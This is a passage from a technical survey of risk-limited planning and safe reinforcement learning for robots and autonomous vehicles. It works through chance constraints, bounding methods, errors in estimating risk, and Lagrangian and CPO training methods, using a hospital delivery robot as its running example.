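If the planner keeps the probability of Fᵢ, a collision at step i, at or below δᵢ for every step, and the δᵢ add up to no more than Δ, the whole plan meets the limit. The planner can then turn each δᵢ into a safety margin. When position errors follow a normal distribution, the margin is the distance that the error exceeds with probability δᵢ.

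For example, a plan might have ten steps, with Δ = 0.01 and a standard error of 10 cm in the robot's position. The shortest path clears a pillar by 27 cm at one step and has plenty of room at the other nine.

| Allocation | Share at the pillar | Margin at the pillar | Share at each other step | Margin at each other step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.001 | 31 cm | 0.001 | 31 cm |
| Uneven | 0.0091 | 24 cm | 0.0001 | 37 cm |

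The risk shares add up to 0.01 in both allocations. With even shares, the robot has to swing wide of the pillar. With uneven shares, it can take the shortest path, and the wider margins elsewhere don't lengthen its path. An optimisation program searches for the best shares. At the optimum, a little extra risk would shorten the path by the same amount at any step where the margin affects the path.

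Without obstacles, finding a plan is a convex problem, which standard software solves reliably. An obstacle makes it harder because the vehicle has to pass on one side or the other. The planner branches on these choices and drops a branch when even an optimistic estimate for it is worse than the best plan found so far. It uses another search of the same kind to choose when to reach each destination. In the tests, computing time grew exponentially with the number of obstacles but changed much less with the number of waypoints.

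### How much Boole's inequality overstates the risk

The sum is exact if no two failures can happen on the same run. If ten failures of probability 0.001 are independent, the true risk is 0.00996, only slightly below the sum of 0.01. In the worst case, the ten failures always happen together, so the true risk is 0.001 and the planner is ten times more cautious than it needs to be.

Patil and Tanaka (2021), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation*, measured the error on 100 simulated paths through random obstacles. Boole's sum differed from the simulated collision probability by 40.6 percentage points on average. Hunter's inequality, which also uses the probability of colliding at both of two given steps, differed by 8.6 points. A cheaper version of it subtracts only the overlap between neighbouring steps:

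Pr(any collision) ≤ Σ Pr(Fₜ) − Σ Pr(Fₜ₋₁ and Fₜ).

If a robot drives along a wall for ten steps, it might have a 0.001 probability of colliding at each step and a 0.0008 probability of colliding at both of any two neighbouring steps. Boole's sum is then 0.01, while this bound is 0.0028. Computing this bound took 0.18 seconds per path, compared with 47 seconds for 100,000 simulated runs.

The large errors come partly from the choice of paths. Patil and Tanaka planned them without a safety margin, so many probably had a high risk of collision, and Boole's sum can be furthest off when the risk is high. By contrast, when Ono and colleagues set a limit of 1%, their plans used about 96% of it. The errors could be larger for planners that divide time into short steps, because a robot that touches a wall for one second may then count as colliding at many steps.

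### Tests of the p-Sulu planner

Ono and colleagues tested the method on a simulated vehicle that had ten steps to get past an obstacle, with Δ = 0.01. They placed the obstacle at random 100 times. The table gives the averages, with cost measuring control effort.

| Method | Probability of failure | Cost | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even shares | 0.0002 | 0.726 | 0.4 s |
| Optimised shares | 0.0095 | 0.672 | 25 s |
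| Optimised shares, allowing for steering corrections | 0.0096 | 0.666 | 55 s |
| 100 simulated runs instead of Boole's inequality | 0.124 | 0.635 | 42 s |

When the allowance was split evenly between steps, the vehicle used only about 2% of it, probably because most steps were nowhere near the obstacle and left their shares unused. Optimising the shares cut the plan's cost by 7% to 8% but took at least 60 times as long. The method based on simulated runs found the lowest-cost plans, but only by exceeding the limit twelvefold. It adjusts the plan until almost all of the 100 simulated runs are safe, and such a plan can easily fail on new runs. Solving a single problem with 300 simulated runs took over an hour.

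The researchers also used a simpler model of the vehicle to run a planner that subtracts a penalty for hitting the obstacle. With a penalty of 10, the probability of failure ranged from 9.6% to 100% depending on where the obstacle was, so a designer who tuned the penalty for one position could not rely on it for another.

In an indoor test, the vehicle could go through a narrow gap or around an obstacle. With a 10% limit on risk, it went through the gap at a cost of 1.21. With a 1% limit, it went around the obstacle at a cost of 3.64. With a 0.1% limit, it kept further away, which raised the cost by only 5%, to 3.84.

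The aircraft tests covered three leisure flights between Provincetown and Bedford, with a 0.01% limit on the chance of entering a no-fly zone. The older Sulu planner, which ignores uncertainty, produced plans with a 23% to 37% chance of entering one. The p-Sulu plans kept the chance below 0.003%. Their cost was 11.5% to 13.6% higher according to the paper's results table, though its text gives 9.5% to 12.8%. Planning took 1 to 6.5 minutes, so passengers would have to wait before take-off, and the planner could not replan quickly if a storm moved.

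The last test simulated a Japanese cargo craft approaching the International Space Station. The planner had to find a path with at most a 0.5% chance of leaving the cone in which the craft's laser navigation works, and at most a 0.5% chance of missing any required position. Its path had risks of 0.24% and 0.29%, respectively, and the researchers estimated that it needed 11.9 kg less fuel than a standard predetermined path. But both risks were below one in a million for the standard path, so the comparison does not show how much fuel the planner would save at equal risk.

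These simulations used the same model of random disturbances as the planner. The planner also checks the vehicle's position only at each time step, and one plotted path appears to cut across an obstacle between two steps. Ono and colleagues suggest tightening the constraints to prevent this.

### Dynamic programming with a price on risk

For problems with a manageable number of discrete states, a planner can return to working backwards if it puts a price on risk. It picks a number λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, and finds the plan π that maximises

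V(π) − λ(er(π) − Δ),

where V(π) is the plan's expected reward and er(π) its execution risk. With λ fixed, this is an ordinary MDP with a penalty for harmful failure, so the planner can solve each state separately. It then raises λ if the resulting plan is too risky, lowers it if the plan is safer than necessary, and repeats.

In the hospital where beds often block the corridor, the search for λ converges to about 79.3, where the ramp (reward 9, risk 0.03) and the porter (reward 6.7, risk 0.001) tie. The planner never chooses the corridor (reward 6.9, risk 0.005) because, as with a fixed penalty, either the ramp or the porter scores higher at every value of λ.

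Unlike a designer guessing at a penalty, though, the planner learns the most it could have missed. No plan within the limit can earn more than the maximum of the expression above, which at λ = 79.3 is 9 − 79.3 × 0.02, or about 7.41. If the planner chooses the porter, it therefore gives up at most 0.71, and its actual loss compared with the corridor is 0.2.

Ayton and Williams report that Ono, Kuwata and Balaram (2012) used this approach on problems with up to millions of states. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) cites work on chance-constrained dynamic programming for "risk-aware robotic space exploration". The method suits a mission with a known map and plenty of time to plan. It is less suitable for a vehicle that updates its map after every sample, because the planner has to calculate the reward and risk of every state for each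 new value of λ.

### Searching through belief states

When the robot cannot observe its state directly, the planner must search through belief states, and there are usually far too many to list. RAO-star, an algorithm by Rodrigues Quemel e Assis Santana, Thiébaux and Williams, builds a graph outwards from the starting belief. Khonji and colleagues describe this graph for a self-driving car, where each belief leads to the available manoeuvres, and each manoeuvre leads to a new belief for every observation the car might make.

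The algorithm scores unexplored beliefs with rough estimates of reward and risk. It must never underestimate reward, or the search could overlook a good plan, and it must never overestimate risk, or the search could discard a plan that meets the limit. The algorithm can ignore most of the graph if the estimates are good, but otherwise it may have to compare nearly all the plans. Ayton and Williams describe the result as the best deterministic plan. Khonji and colleagues write that it is not always the best, and point to their own algorithm for plans of a fixed length, which runs in polynomial time and guarantees how close its plan comes to the best one.

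Low estimates of risk are harmless if the search runs to the end, but they can hide danger if it stops early. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a risk limit of 2/3. The search has found a 1/4 chance of a bad ending and has counted one unexplored state as having no risk. If it stops there, it returns a plan with an apparent risk of 1/4. The unexplored state adds another 1/2, so the true risk is 3/4, which is over the limit.

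Their remedy is an algorithm called RAMCP, which counts everything unexplored as a failure. The upper bound on risk, U, starts at 1 and falls only when a simulated run ends well. For an action a that can lead to several observations o,

U(a) = 1 − Σ Pr(o) × (1 − U(o)).

Suppose an action leads to one observation with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3. The search has found a continuation with a risk of 0.1 after the first and has not explored the second. RAMCP bounds the risk at 1 − 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.37. An algorithm that counts unexplored states as safe would put it at 0.07. If the bound is still above the limit when time runs out, RAMCP can report that it has no guarantee and choose the action with the lowest bound.

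This is the right default for a dangerous machine, but it takes a lot of computing, because to prove that a plan meets a 1% limit, the search has to find successful runs that together cover 99% of the probability. Chatterjee and colleagues compared randomised and fixed plans under much looser limits, where failure meant ending with too low a payoff. In a simulated maze with 67,584 states and a limit of 0.41, randomised plans earned 1,167 on average and fixed plans 645. In a smaller maze with a limit of 0.3, the averages were 696 and 107. An operator who rules out randomised plans may therefore give up far more than the hospital's 0.5 per trip.

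### A test for each possible run

Ayton and Williams make the problem easier by replacing the limit on the whole plan with a stricter test that their Vulcan algorithm can apply to each possible run separately. For a fixed limit Δ, a run that stays safe passes if

(1 − S) / S ≤ Δ, where S = (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − rₙ)

and rᵢ is the immediate risk of the i-th action. Runs that end in failure pass automatically and count as zero.

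The test works because the average of (1 − S)/S over all runs, with failed runs counted as zero, equals the plan's execution risk. On the original ramp, the risks of 0.01 and 0.0202 give S = 0.97, so the ratio for a safe run is 0.03/0.97, or 0.0309. Safe runs make up 97% of all runs, and 0.97 × 0.0309 is 0.03, the execution risk. If no run's ratio exceeds Δ, the average cannot exceed it either. The planner can therefore reject a run without knowing what the robot would do in any other branch. In the example with five moves, it has to examine at most 7,776 runs instead of 600 trillion plans. For a limit that rises with reward, the planner compares the same ratio with the risk that the run's reward allows. It uses the average reward of each action so that one unlucky result does not rule out a good plan.

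The test can also reject the best plan. In the lift example, the quick route has a ratio of 0.016/0.984, or 0.0163, so Vulcan rejects it even when the lift works. The robot then always takes the careful route and earns 8 instead of 9. Unlike the original limit, Vulcan's test doesn't allow low risk on some trips to offset high risk on others. A hospital may prefer Vulcan's test because it would keep the robot off the ramp on wet days.

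Vulcan saves time by using Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many runs rather than every possible one and concentrates on actions that have done well or that it has rarely tried. When a simulated run fails the test, Vulcan deletes the last action and tries another. Before returning a plan, it checks any immediate results of the plan's actions that it has not yet simulated. But if it stops early, its guarantee covers only the part of the plan it has explored.

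Ayton and Williams measured the loss on a game with three gambling machines, each of which might break and end the game. In games of two to eight plays, the plan that Vulcan converges to earned at most 3.3% less than the best fixed plan. When they varied the limit in a game of four plays, the loss, when there was one, averaged 4.45% and occasionally exceeded 6%.

A version that examines every run was about 600 times faster than the exact method on a game of six plays. In a game of ten plays, RAO-star needed 3,516 seconds. Vulcan always returned a complete plan within 310 seconds, and its plans earned 1.2% less on average. RAO-star was about twice as fast on games of up to seven plays, so Vulcan is faster only on larger problems.

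The largest test had about 3.5 × 10¹³ possible histories. A simulated vehicle had nine moves in which to collect samples near two obstacles, and Vulcan planned its route in three minutes. The vehicle went through the gap between the obstacles if its earlier samples were good enough to justify the risk, and otherwise turned away. Exact methods can't solve a problem this large, so nobody knows how far Vulcan's plan fell short of the best one.

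### Learning to predict failure

RAO-star needs a person to supply an estimate of risk for unexplored beliefs. *ConstrainedZero* (2024) describes a planner that learns this estimate instead. A neural network trained on past experience estimates the probability of failure from a belief state, and a tree search uses the estimate to choose among actions that appear to meet the limit.

The learned number is usually more informative than an assumption that an unexplored state is safe or certain to fail. But it can be too high or too low, so it does not guarantee that the plan meets the limit. *ConstrainedZero* therefore adjusts its target level of safety during the search with adaptive conformal inference, a method that tightens or loosens a threshold in response to errors. The paper acknowledges that this may still miss the target when the planner relies on approximations. It also lists the computation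 needed for training as a drawback and leaves separate limits for different kinds of failure to future work.

Later work has mostly looked for stronger guarantees. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) cites a 2025 paper from Indelman's group on an "anytime" planner, one that can stop at any moment and still return a plan, with a proof that its plans converge. In *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, Pariente and Indelman (2026) drop the limit on the whole plan, which removes the link between branches. At each step they replace the expected cost with its CVaR, the mean cost over the worst share of the states the robot might be in. Only the cost calculation changes, so almost any existing POMDP planner can be used. They also prove a bound on the error of the planner's estimates. An operator who needs to keep the risk of a whole delivery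 below 1% would still have to check that separately.

*Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) keeps a limit on the whole path but does not assume that the planner knows exactly how the robot moves. It requires the real robot to complete its task safely with probability at least 1 − α, averaged over planning problems drawn from the same source. A robot could therefore meet a 1% limit on failure while always failing in one building out of a hundred, if it never failed in the others.

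## When the estimated risk is wrong

A planner that keeps its estimated execution risk below Δ guarantees that limit in the real building only if its model is right. The hospital robot's model gives the corridor a risk of 0.005. If the real risk is 0.02, every planner that uses the lower figure will still accept the corridor under a 1% limit, and about one trip in 50 will end in harm. If the lower figure comes from a language-model agent judging its own chances, overconfidence makes the underestimate worse.

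A risk estimate can be wrong even when it is based on careful measurement. The hospital may have run too few trials, or the planner may have chosen the plan because its estimated risk was low by chance. The robot's errors may follow a different distribution from the one in the model, or the model may omit the kind of failure that occurs.

### Too few trials

Suppose the hospital tests a route n times and nobody is hurt. If the true risk is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. Drug-safety specialists call this the "rule of three" and use it when a side effect does not appear in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its discussion in the medical literature back to 1975.

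To certify a risk of 0.01, the hospital therefore needs about 300 clean trials, and for 0.001 it needs about 3,000. A single harmful failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so certifying 0.001 would then take about 4,700 trials. A robot whose risk is exactly 0.001 has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without harm. To have a 90% chance, it needs a risk of about 0.000035, nearly 30 times lower than 0.001.

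Kalra and Paddock conclude in *Driving to Safety* that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries from self-driving cars. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, they calculated that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a failure to demonstrate with 95% confidence a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance.

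The mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* replies that developers always have other reasons to trust a vehicle, so one should ask how much the driving adds to them. Suppose tests of the hospital robot's brakes and sensors justify as much confidence as 2,000 clean trips. About 1,000 real clean trips would then be enough to support a risk estimate of 0.001. This reasoning is more sensible, but the hospital now has to defend the figure of 2,000, and it has no trial of the whole robot to check it against.

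The rule of three also assumes that somebody would have noticed any harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were before interpreting a count of zero. A robot that logs only hard collisions could record 3,000 trips without harm even if it had run over people's toes. The rule also assumes that the trials resemble the work. A hospital will not test a dangerous route on patients, so it uses dummies, an empty wing or a simulator, and the result then applies only to those test conditions.

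### Choosing the plan that looks safest

Suppose the robot has 20 candidate routes, each with a true risk of 0.02, which is above the limit of Δ = 0.01, and tests each route 100 times. A given route has a chance of 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, of showing no failures. The chance that at least one of the 20 shows none is 1 − 0.867²⁰, or about 94%. A planner that looks for low estimated risk will then choose a route with no failures and estimate its risk as zero. It would also accept a route with one failure, and it is almost certain to find a route with at most one.

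*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the general phenomenon. If a decision-maker always takes the option with the best estimate, the chosen option will on average turn out worse than its estimate, even if each estimate taken alone is unbiased. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. So its error (estimate minus true value) is at least as large as the best option's error, which averages zero.

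In an example that Ben-Haim reproduces from the 2006 paper, three options all have a true value of zero, and the errors in their estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, rising to 1.54 with ten options. The effect shrinks when the options' true values differ, though more slowly than the paper first reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives an average disappointment of 0.54, instead of the published 0.22, when the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart. In that case, the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time.

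Choosing among options adds less bias when their estimates share the same errors. If every route's estimate uses the same wrong figure for the floor's grip, choosing among the routes adds no further bias from that figure, but the estimates are all still wrong, which is not much better.

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, stresses that a decision can be sound even when the estimate attached to it is wrong. This holds for a choice among the 20 routes, because they are equally dangerous and the robot loses nothing by taking the clean one. But a chance constraint also compares the estimate with a fixed limit, so an estimate that is too low can lead the robot to conclude that the route is permitted when it should have asked the porter. The post also describes decision trees in which one picks the option with the better estimate at each branch and then averages over the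 branches, which makes the naive value of the whole tree too high. A planner that works backwards through many states makes much the same error whenever it has estimated its probabilities from limited data.

The simplest fix is to test the chosen route again. In 100 new trials it will have two failures on average, and only a 13% chance of having none. The hospital can instead widen its confidence bound. After 100 trials of a single route with no failures, the 95% upper bound on its risk is about 0.03. But if all 20 routes had a risk of 0.03, there would be a 62% chance that at least one of them had no failures, so a "95%" bound on the chosen route would be badly misleading. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) describes the same problem with ordinary confidence intervals, for example when they are used for the policy that did best in a randomised trial. Dividing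 the permitted 5% chance of error among the 20 routes raises the bound after n trials without a failure from about 3/n to about 6/n, so each of the 20 routes needs only about twice as many trials as a single route would.

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction, in which the decision-maker combines each estimate with a prior judgement of what such options are usually worth. If the hospital's earlier experience of similar routes counts as 2 failures in 100 trips, then 100 trials without a failure lower the estimate to 2/200, or 0.01, instead of zero. If the prior is right, the correction removes the curse. Here 0.01 is still too low, because a prior that correctly described these 20 identical routes would have kept the estimate at 0.02. Ben-Haim asks where the prior should come from, and for a new robot there may be no good answer. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compares several corrections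 and finds that the best one depends on how different the options are. When they are similar, as here, it favours cross-fitting, which uses one part of the data to choose an option and another to estimate its value.

### The shape of the distribution

Safety margins like those of the p-Sulu planner assume that position errors are normal, which for a risk of 0.001 means a margin of 3.1 standard deviations. A planner that knows only the mean and the standard deviation can use Cantelli's inequality, also called the one-sided Chebyshev inequality:

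Pr(error ≥ k standard deviations above the mean) ≤ 1 / (1 + k²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.001 gives k = √999, or about 31.6. *Non-Gaussian Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Vehicles under Agent Uncertainty* (Wang, Jasour and Williams, 2020) lists two bounds that lie in between. One assumes that the distribution has a single peak, and the other assumes that it is also symmetric. The margins below follow from their formulas.

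| What the planner assumes | Bound on the risk | Margin for a risk of 0.01 | Margin for a risk of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | exact | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| One peak, symmetric (Gauss) | 2 / (9k²) | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| One peak (Vysochanskij–Petunin) | 4 / (9(1 + k²)) | 6.6 | 21.1 |
| Mean and standard deviation only (Cantelli) | 1 / (1 + k²) | 9.9 | 31.6 |

For a robot whose error has a standard deviation of 10 cm, the margin grows from 31 cm to 3.16 m, which is wider than many corridors. The margin is this large because the bound allows for a robot that is 3 mm off to one side on 999 trips in 1,000 and 3.16 m off to the other side on the remaining trip. That robot's error also has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 cm. A robot that occasionally mistakes one doorway for another could behave roughly this way.

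Even a milder departure from the normal distribution can make a planner exceed a tight risk limit. Suppose the robot's error has a standard deviation of 10 cm on most trips, but 1 m on the one trip in 200 when a wheel slips. The overall standard deviation is 12.2 cm. A planner that assumes a normal distribution sets a margin of 38 cm for a risk of 0.001, but the true risk is 0.0018. If the hospital tightens the limit to 0.0001, the planner adds 8 cm and the true risk falls only to 0.0016, sixteen times the limit. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from wheel slips, which usually cause errors too large for an extra 8 cm of margin to make much difference.

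Cantelli's inequality is an example of a distributionally robust constraint, which requires

Pr(harmful failure) ≤ Δ for every distribution in a chosen set.

Here the set contains every distribution with the given mean and standard deviation. Another common choice is every distribution within a stated distance of the recorded data. A larger set lets the planner assume less but requires wider margins.

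Wang and colleagues used such bounds to plan a U-turn near another vehicle whose future positions were uncertain. The simulated car turned more widely and slowly than one that considered only the other vehicle's average predicted position. Planning took 12.9 milliseconds on average, fast enough to repeat while driving. When the predictions included several possible maneuvers, such as turning or going straight, bounding each one separately gave a tighter result. Because a car can travel only so far in a given time, they also tried cutting off the predictions at two standard deviations. The planner then found a path more often, and its paths scored better on the planner's objective. They acknowledge that the bounds can still be too cautious. The bounds also take the predicted distributions as given, so they are wrong if the prediction system misjudges where pedestrians are heading.

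### When the mean and spread are estimates

Suppose a robot must limit its risk of hitting a wall whose position it has measured n times. It takes the average measurement and adds the margin that would meet the limit if the distribution were normal and the average were exact. Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour (2021) show in *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* that the true risk exceeds the limit half the time, however large n is, because the average is as likely to fall on the dangerous side of the true position as on the safe side. The excess can be small, though, and it tends to shrink as n grows. With a limit of 0.01 and an average that is one standard error off on the dangerous side, the true risk is 0.013 after 100 measurements and 0.0103 after 10,000.

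They widen the margin to allow for errors in the estimated mean and spread. This allowance shrinks towards zero as measurements accumulate. The guarantee now involves two probabilities. For example, there may be 99.9% confidence that the robot's risk of collision is at most 5%. To reach that confidence over ten steps and five obstacles, the planner must use bounds that each fail only once in 100,000 times. Using such strict bounds widens the margin only slightly, because the allowance grows slowly as the required confidence rises.

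In a simulation, a robot had to get past two walls whose positions were uncertain while keeping the risk of collision to at most 5%. The researchers gave it 1,259 samples of each wall and repeated the experiment 100 times.

| Method | True risk of collision |
|---|---|
| Exact mean and spread known | about 4.8% |
| Estimated mean and spread, with the allowance | about 1% to 2% |
| Scenario approach: the plan must be safe for every sample | 0% to 1% |

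With the allowance, the robot used less than half of its permitted risk and ended slightly further from its target. The scenario approach assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, but it sent the robot on an even wider path and needed 25,292 constraints instead of 132. Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour's method assumes that the errors are normal, so it would fail if a wheel slipped.

### Bounded disturbances

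A designer can also avoid probabilities and assume only that disturbances stay within fixed bounds, such as a speed between 9 and 11 metres per second. In *Funnel Libraries for Real-Time Robust Feedback Motion Planning*, Majumdar and Tedrake (2017) compute in advance a "funnel" around each manoeuvre, a region that the vehicle cannot leave while the bounds hold. They look for a function that measures how far the vehicle has strayed, scaled so that 1 marks the funnel's edge, and check that no permitted disturbance can push a vehicle across that edge. In flight, the planner picks a manoeuvre whose funnel is clear of obstacles.

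A path that looks safer can have a less safe funnel. In one simulation, a vehicle could go straight between two close obstacles or swerve around both. The planned swerve stayed further from the obstacles, but variations in speed affected it more, and only the straight path had a funnel that touched neither obstacle.

Majumdar and Tedrake tested the method on a 77-gram model aeroplane. In 30 flights of one manoeuvre, the aeroplane stayed inside the funnel every time. By the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%. The funnel for that manoeuvre also did not allow for disturbances or model error, so the flights tested the aircraft model more than the handling of gusts. The aeroplane then flew 15 obstacle courses and cleared 14. On the other, it clipped a pole during an aggressive turn that pushed its control surfaces to their limits. The researchers had left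 those limits out of the funnel calculation to save computing time.

A wider bound gives more protection but widens the funnels, so fewer fit between the obstacles. No bound protects against a disturbance that exceeds it. If gusts exceed the bound on at most one flight in 1,000, and the rest of the model holds, the risk is at most 0.001. Showing that such gusts are this rare takes about 3,000 flights' worth of wind records with no gust above the bound, but a designer can collect those records without crashing anything.

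### Failures that the model leaves out

Robust constraints, allowances for position error and bounds on wheel slip account only for uncertainty in the quantities somebody has listed. Suppose the hospital's model covers wheel slip, position error and the movements of people, and a visitor's scarf catches in a wheel. The model has no state in which a scarf is caught, so every distribution in a robust constraint's set gives the event a probability of zero. An allowance for position error doesn't include it, and a bound on wheel slip doesn't rule it out.

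Trials of the whole robot come closest to covering such failures, because every injury counts, whatever its cause. But the results apply in service only if the cause is as common there as it was in the trials. For example, three thousand trips in July provide little evidence about failures involving scarves, because few people wear them in summer. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* acknowledges that the assumption of unchanged conditions is normally wrong. Conformal methods, which need no assumption about the shape of a distribution, also depend on new cases resembling the old ones.

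If u is the probability that something outside the model happens on a trip, the most a planner can promise is

Pr(harmful failure) ≤ Δ + u.

The planner controls only Δ. If u is 0.02, tightening Δ from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the total from 0.03 to 0.021, but the robot may have to give up most of its useful routes. The hospital can roughly estimate u from past incidents whose causes nobody had listed beforehand, but a new machine has few such incidents.

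It may be more useful to make the robot detect when its situation no longer fits the model. On a few of Majumdar and Tedrake's launches, something went wrong at the start, for example when the aeroplane touched the operator's hand as it left the launcher. The aeroplane then began its flight outside most or all of its funnels, so the planner found no acceptable manoeuvre, switched off the propeller and let it glide, usually into a safety net. This worked because the fault affected the aeroplane's position and speed, which the planner was already measuring. A scarf around a wheel might not affect those measurements until it had tightened.

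## Learning without doing harm

An agent whose model is wrong can improve it by acting and recording what happens. In reinforcement learning, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward it can expect after taking action a in state s. After each action it receives a reward r, observes the next state s′ and adjusts the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much a single experience counts. Suppose the hospital robot values the ramp at 9 and then fails to deliver, so that it earns 0 and the job ends. With α = 0.1, its estimate drops to 8.1. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but it also has to try the others, or it would never discover that a neglected action is better.

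The robot also learns about harmful failures by having them. If it tries the ramp, the corridor and the porter 300 times each, it will cause about 11 harmful failures on average, nine of them on the ramp. It may then settle on the corridor, which meets the hospital's limit of Δ = 0.01, but the 300 training trips on the ramp carried three times the permitted risk. A designer who trains the robot in simulation can ignore this, as long as the simulator resembles the building. When a heavy robot learns among patients, harm during training matters as much as harm afterwards, and a method that limits one may not limit the other.

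### Learning to avoid error states

Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, gave an early method for learning a plan under a chance constraint. Ono and colleagues knew of no other work that had put such a constraint on a Markov decision process. The designer marks some states as error states, which end the run. The agent receives a second signal, worth 1 if it enters an error state and 0 otherwise, and learns its execution risk from this signal much as it learns its expected reward. It then looks for the plan that maximises

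ξ V − ρ,

where V is the expected reward, ρ the execution risk and ξ a weight. The weight starts at zero, so the agent first learns the plan with the lowest risk. If even that plan exceeds the limit, no plan can meet it. Otherwise the agent raises ξ in small steps, learning again after each one, until the risk passes the limit.

Geibel and Wysotzki tested this on a grid of 36 squares with 11 error states along two edges. One goal lay next to the error states and the other in the far corner. Moves went in the wrong direction 21% of the time, and the risk from every starting square had to stay below 0.13. The plan with the highest reward, 0.46 on average, exceeded the limit from two starting squares. The plan with the lowest risk met the limit everywhere but earned less, 0.442, partly because it sent the agent to the distant goal from squares near the closer one. The algorithm stopped at ξ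 = 0.64 with a plan between the two that met the limit.

Dividing the formula by ξ gives V − ρ/ξ, so the agent is in effect learning a penalty for harmful failure, here about 1.6 times the reward for reaching a goal. The method therefore has the same shortcoming as any fixed penalty, and the agent would never choose the corridor in the hospital where beds often block it. The method also limits only the risk of the final plan, and while learning, the agent finds out which actions are dangerous by entering error states.

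### A multiplier that follows the measured cost

Most later methods adjust the penalty continuously while the agent learns. According to *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025), a paper on a rival approach, they dominate safe reinforcement learning without a model. The designer sets a limit d on some measured cost C, such as the share of trips that end in harm. The agent learns to maximise reward minus λ times cost, as a planner with a price on risk does, and after each round of experience it updates the multiplier:

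λ ← max(0, λ + α(C − d)).

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price of violation.

With the original hospital routes and d = 0.01, the robot prefers the ramp when λ is below 40 and the corridor when it is above. Suppose α is 900, λ starts at 0, each round is 1,000 trips, and the robot has already learned each route's reward and risk. Each round on the ramp has a measured harmful failure rate of 0.03, so λ rises by 18. The robot takes the ramp for three rounds, until λ reaches 54, and causes about 90 harmful failures where the limit would allow 30. It then takes the corridor, where λ falls by 4.5 per round, and returns to the ramp after four rounds, when λ is 36. From then on it spends one round in five on the ramp. Its average risk is then exactly 1%, but its risk in every fifth round is three times the limit.

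Another reason real training oscillates is that a neural network changes its behaviour gradually. The multiplier λ adds up past excesses, so it keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is already falling. By the time the cost falls to the limit, λ is too high and the agent becomes overcautious. The multiplier then falls too far, and the cost climbs again. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this as a familiar problem with what engineers call integral control. They added one term that responds to the present excess and another that responds to how fast the cost is changing, so λ can rise before the cost crosses the limit.

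### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, had earlier dealt with the lag by computing a new multiplier at each update instead of carrying over the old one. Their algorithm, CPO, uses recent experience to estimate how a small change of plan would affect reward and cost. It then looks for the change that gains the most reward while keeping the estimated cost within the limit and the new plan within a distance δ of the old one. Solving this problem produces the new multiplier.

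The estimates are accurate only near the old plan, so the new plan can still exceed the limit. Achiam and colleagues prove that its expected cost is at most

d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest change in expected future cost, in any state, from taking one action by the new plan and then returning to the old one. This is a weak guarantee when the agent looks far ahead. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the second term is about 1,400ε, so an ε of only 0.01 adds 14 to the limit. The working version also relies on approximations that the proof leaves out. If it finds itself over the limit with no permitted change available, it takes a step that only reduces cost.

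In tests on simulated robots, CPO did much better than this bound. One task rewarded a four-legged robot for running in a wide circle but limited how much it could stray outside a narrower safe area. CPO kept the robot close to the limit. With a learned multiplier, the robot roughly met the limit until it learned to run, then went well over it because the penalty needed to restrain it rose faster than the updates could follow. Fixed penalties did worse. With a penalty of 1, the robot far exceeded the limit, and with a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

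Later comparisons were less favourable to CPO. *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark covering many kinds of robot, found that methods based on CPO sacrificed safety to keep rewards high, especially on robots with many joints, and that learned multipliers were safer overall. *Saute RL* (2022) reports training costs for a simulated car that has to reach a goal. The average cost was 19.9 for an agent with no constraint, 16.8 for CPO and 13.7 for the method of Stooke and colleagues. But the worst 1% of results started at 68, 73 and 83 respectively, so the method with the lowest average had the worst extremes. A constraint on expected cost does not prevent this. Researchers still build on CPO, for example in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026).

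### Violations in training and afterwards

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, report violation rates both during training and for finished plans. Their method, ADRC, continually estimates how noise and changes in the plan are affecting the cost, and sets the multiplier to counteract that effect. It also starts with a target near the agent's current cost and gradually tightens it to the real limit, so it deliberately permits violations early in training.

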